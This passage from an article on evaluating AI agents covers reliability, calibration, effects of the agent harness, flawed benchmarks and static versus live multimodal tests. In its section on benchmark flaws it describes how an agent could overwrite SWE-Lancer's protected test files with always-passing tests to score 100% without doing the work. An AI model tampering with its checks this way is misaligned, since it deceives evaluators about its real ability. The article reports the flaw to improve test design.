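Over those two years, reliability improved only slightly while accuracy rose much more. Reliability improved moderately on the airline tasks and hardly at all on GAIA. Most models handled injected tool failures well, but some did noticeably worse when an instruction was reworded. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models can solve a problem in more ways, so they vary more between attempts.

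Calibration, the match between confidence and success rates, has improved in recent models. But good calibration isn't enough for a user to know which attempts to check. An agent that succeeds 80% of the time and always reports 80% confidence is perfectly calibrated, yet it reports the same confidence when it fails as when it succeeds. Models' ability to distinguish their failures from their successes has generally improved on the airline tasks but not on GAIA, where some of the newest models did worse.

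The ThinkingBox results suggest that consistency has improved in some newer models. Among tasks a model passed at least once, the share it passed every time was 25% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 60% for Opus 5. The share was 28% for GPT-5.4 and 64% for GPT-6 Astra, but only 19% for GPT-5.6 Sol, which was released between them, so progress isn't steady. This share also mixes consistency with ability, because more of the tasks are easy for a more capable model.

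Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of their overall reliability score because an average can hide a rare disaster. An agent that behaves well 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe the other 1% would still have a good average. They also argue that an agent working alone needs to be more reliable than one whose work a person reviews.

### How much of the score belongs to the harness?

Testing an agent means testing a model in a particular harness. *When Agents Fail* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured how much the harness matters by running four models in four general-purpose harnesses. The table shows the average success of two of the models over four attempts at 45 software tasks from SWE-bench.

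| Model | In the Codex CLI harness | In the OpenCode harness |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash Preview | 36.1% | 32.2% |
| MiniMax M3 | 30.6% | 62.8% |

A developer who tested only with Codex CLI would conclude that DeepSeek's model was better at these tasks, while one who tested only with OpenCode would conclude that MiniMax's was much better. No harness was best for everything. On a long-context planning test, MiniMax M3 scored 87.0% in Codex CLI and 21.0% in OpenCode.

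The largest differences between harnesses can be hard to explain. On ClawMark, which simulates office work over several days and includes images, Kimi K2.7 scored 70.4 out of 100 in OpenCode and 12.0 in Codex CLI. Every attempt in Codex CLI ended normally, so crashes weren't the cause. Kimi also scored about 12 in a third harness, Pi CLI. There, it often planned an action in its reasoning but never made the tool call. But attempts with this fault scored almost the same as attempts without it, so it explains little of the gap.

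The number of attempts also affects the score. MiniMax M3 in OpenCode solved 62.8% of the software tasks on an average attempt, but 82.2% in at least one of four attempts. More thinking can also raise scores, as it did for several models on the Rails tasks. A useful report therefore includes the harness, the effort setting, the number of attempts and the limits on time and money.

Giving every model the same harness makes the conditions equal, but it can favour whichever model happens to suit that harness. Letting each developer choose a harness shows what the best available combination can do, but the harness then accounts for some of the result. Zhang and colleagues recommend testing several combinations of model and harness on the same tasks.

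### When doing nothing earns credit

The tests may be faulty. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) examined ten popular tests of agents for two kinds of flaw. A test lacks task validity if an agent can succeed without the ability the test is meant to measure, or fail despite having it. It lacks outcome validity if the grade doesn't match whether the agent succeeded. Seven of the ten tests had flaws in task validity, and seven had flaws in outcome validity.

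A striking example is τ-bench. In 38% of its airline tasks, the customer wants something impossible, such as a change to a ticket that can't be changed under the rules. The agent should refuse, so it passes if the database is unchanged at the end. An agent that returned empty responses passed all these tasks, and its score of 38% was higher than that of an agent built on GPT-4o that tried to help its customers.

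This flaw comes from checking only the final state. A tester could require the agent to look up the relevant rule and explain the refusal, or could at least publish the score of an agent that does nothing. ThinkingBox's reviewers had to confirm that each task's checks would reject an agent that took no action.

Another flaw let an agent interfere with its own test. SWE-Lancer, a set of paid software jobs, kept its test files in a password-protected archive on the computer where the agent worked. Zhu and colleagues found that an agent could replace files in the archive without the password. By substituting tests that always pass, it could score 100% without finishing any jobs.

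Faults in a test can also lower scores. In the Chrome section of OSWorld, a test of agents that use ordinary computer programs, 13 of 46 tasks had stopped working because websites had changed since the test's release. As a result, the test underestimated one agent's performance in that section by 28 percentage points.

Newer tests have problems too. *Iteratively improving public benchmarks* (Wu and Jiang, 2026) describes a November audit by Microsoft that found flaws in 22 tasks from two tests of coding agents, 12 from DeepSWE and 10 from Terminal-Bench 4.0. Ten of the tasks had badly designed graders, nine had ambiguous instructions or results that were hard to evaluate, and three had faulty environments. The auditors examined failed attempts, so they were likely to find tasks where good work fails. Finding tasks where bad work passes would require examining successful attempts too.

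Errors in the answer key can also make a good agent look unreliable, because an agent that is confident and right looks overconfident when the key marks its answer wrong. Rabanser and colleagues used only 26 of τ-bench's 50 airline tasks because earlier researchers had found errors in the other 24. The agents' measured calibration was noticeably better on those 26 tasks than on the full set.

Zhu and colleagues recommend freezing the environment when a test comes out, so that everyone faces the same tasks. Rabanser and colleagues want tests that change, because a real agent has to cope with new data formats and different wording. A test can do both if its designers control the changes. For example, it could include a hundred fixed versions of the airline's site, each with different field names and page layouts. Researchers could then repeat any result exactly and still find out whether an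 agent depends on one layout.

### Three ways to test an agent that sees

For a multimodal agent, testers can choose how much of the environment to include.

| Kind of test | What the model does in the flight task | What the test misses |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed image questions | Reads the cheapest Thursday fare in a screenshot | Whether the agent would have found that page |
| Recorded steps | Chooses the next click after a person's earlier clicks | Whether the agent can recover from its own mistakes |
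| Live tasks | Rebooks the flight on a working site | Often, which ability was missing when the agent fails |

Mind2Web, a 2023 collection of more than 2,000 web tasks, tests models on saved pages and clicks from people who carried out the tasks on real websites. At every step, a model has to choose what the person chose. If it picks the wrong button, the next step still shows the page the person reached, so the mistake doesn't affect later steps. A model can also lose credit for taking a different route that would have worked.

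Online-Mind2Web moved this kind of test to live websites. Xue, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *An Illusion of Progress?*, gave web agents 300 tasks on 136 sites and had people judge the results. The agent Browser Use finished about 30% of the tasks, although its developers had reported 89% on WebVoyager, an earlier test that also used live websites. Most agents did no better than a simple one from early 2024. OpenAI's Operator was an exception, at about 61%.

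These agents are now outdated, but the comparison still shows that a test on live websites can be easy. A Google search was enough to solve many of WebVoyager's tasks. How testers judged success also affected the reported scores.

OSWorld gives agents real programs on a virtual computer that testers can reset. A script then checks the resulting files or settings. When the test came out in 2024, the best model completed about 12% of its 369 tasks, compared with 72% for people. By September 2025, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had reached 61% on OSWorld-Verified, a version with many corrections. Models had clearly improved, but the two scores aren't strictly comparable because the test had also changed. The broken Chrome tasks also show that a virtual computer gives testers little control if its browser opens the real internet.

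*Theory of Space* (2026) isolates the ability to decide where to look, which fixed images don't test. Models had to learn the layout of simulated rooms by moving around and observing, and then answer questions about it. They did significantly worse than when they were given observations without having to explore. They also explored less efficiently than simple programs written for the purpose.

The researchers regularly asked the models to describe their current picture of the rooms. Perception caused some of the errors, but the models also lost track of things they had previously got right. When objects moved, models often kept their old beliefs despite new evidence, especially when they worked from images instead of text. Scoring only the final answers would not have distinguished these kinds of error.

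### The case for static tests

Static tests remain useful partly because they are cheap. If a model's true success rate is around 50%, the standard error of its measured score on *n* independent questions is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.5 \times 0.5}{n}}$$

or 1.6 percentage points with 1,000 questions and 7.1 points with 50. A developer can ask 1,000 questions about screenshots in the time it takes to run a much smaller number of live tasks. A real improvement of five points would probably show up in the first test and could easily disappear in the noise of the second.

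Static tests are also easy to repeat. A screenshot from last year is still the same image, while last year's website may be gone. If a new model does better on the same screenshots, the website can't be the reason. (The model may have seen the questions during training, however, which is a risk with any published test.)

Their greatest advantage is in diagnosis. Suppose an agent fails to rebook the flight. The developer can take the screenshots from the attempt and ask the model which flights arrive by Thursday evening, where the "Change flight" button is and which date is selected. If it can't find the button, better visual grounding might help. If it answers everything correctly, the developer should look for other causes, such as a page that changed before the click or a harness that discarded an earlier screenshot.

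But good results on separate questions don't predict success on the whole task. In a static test, the tester has already chosen the relevant screenshot, and a wrong answer doesn't lead to an unfamiliar page. Developers can therefore use static tests to reject weak models early and to investigate failures, but they have to run the agent to find out whether the traveller ends up with the right ticket.
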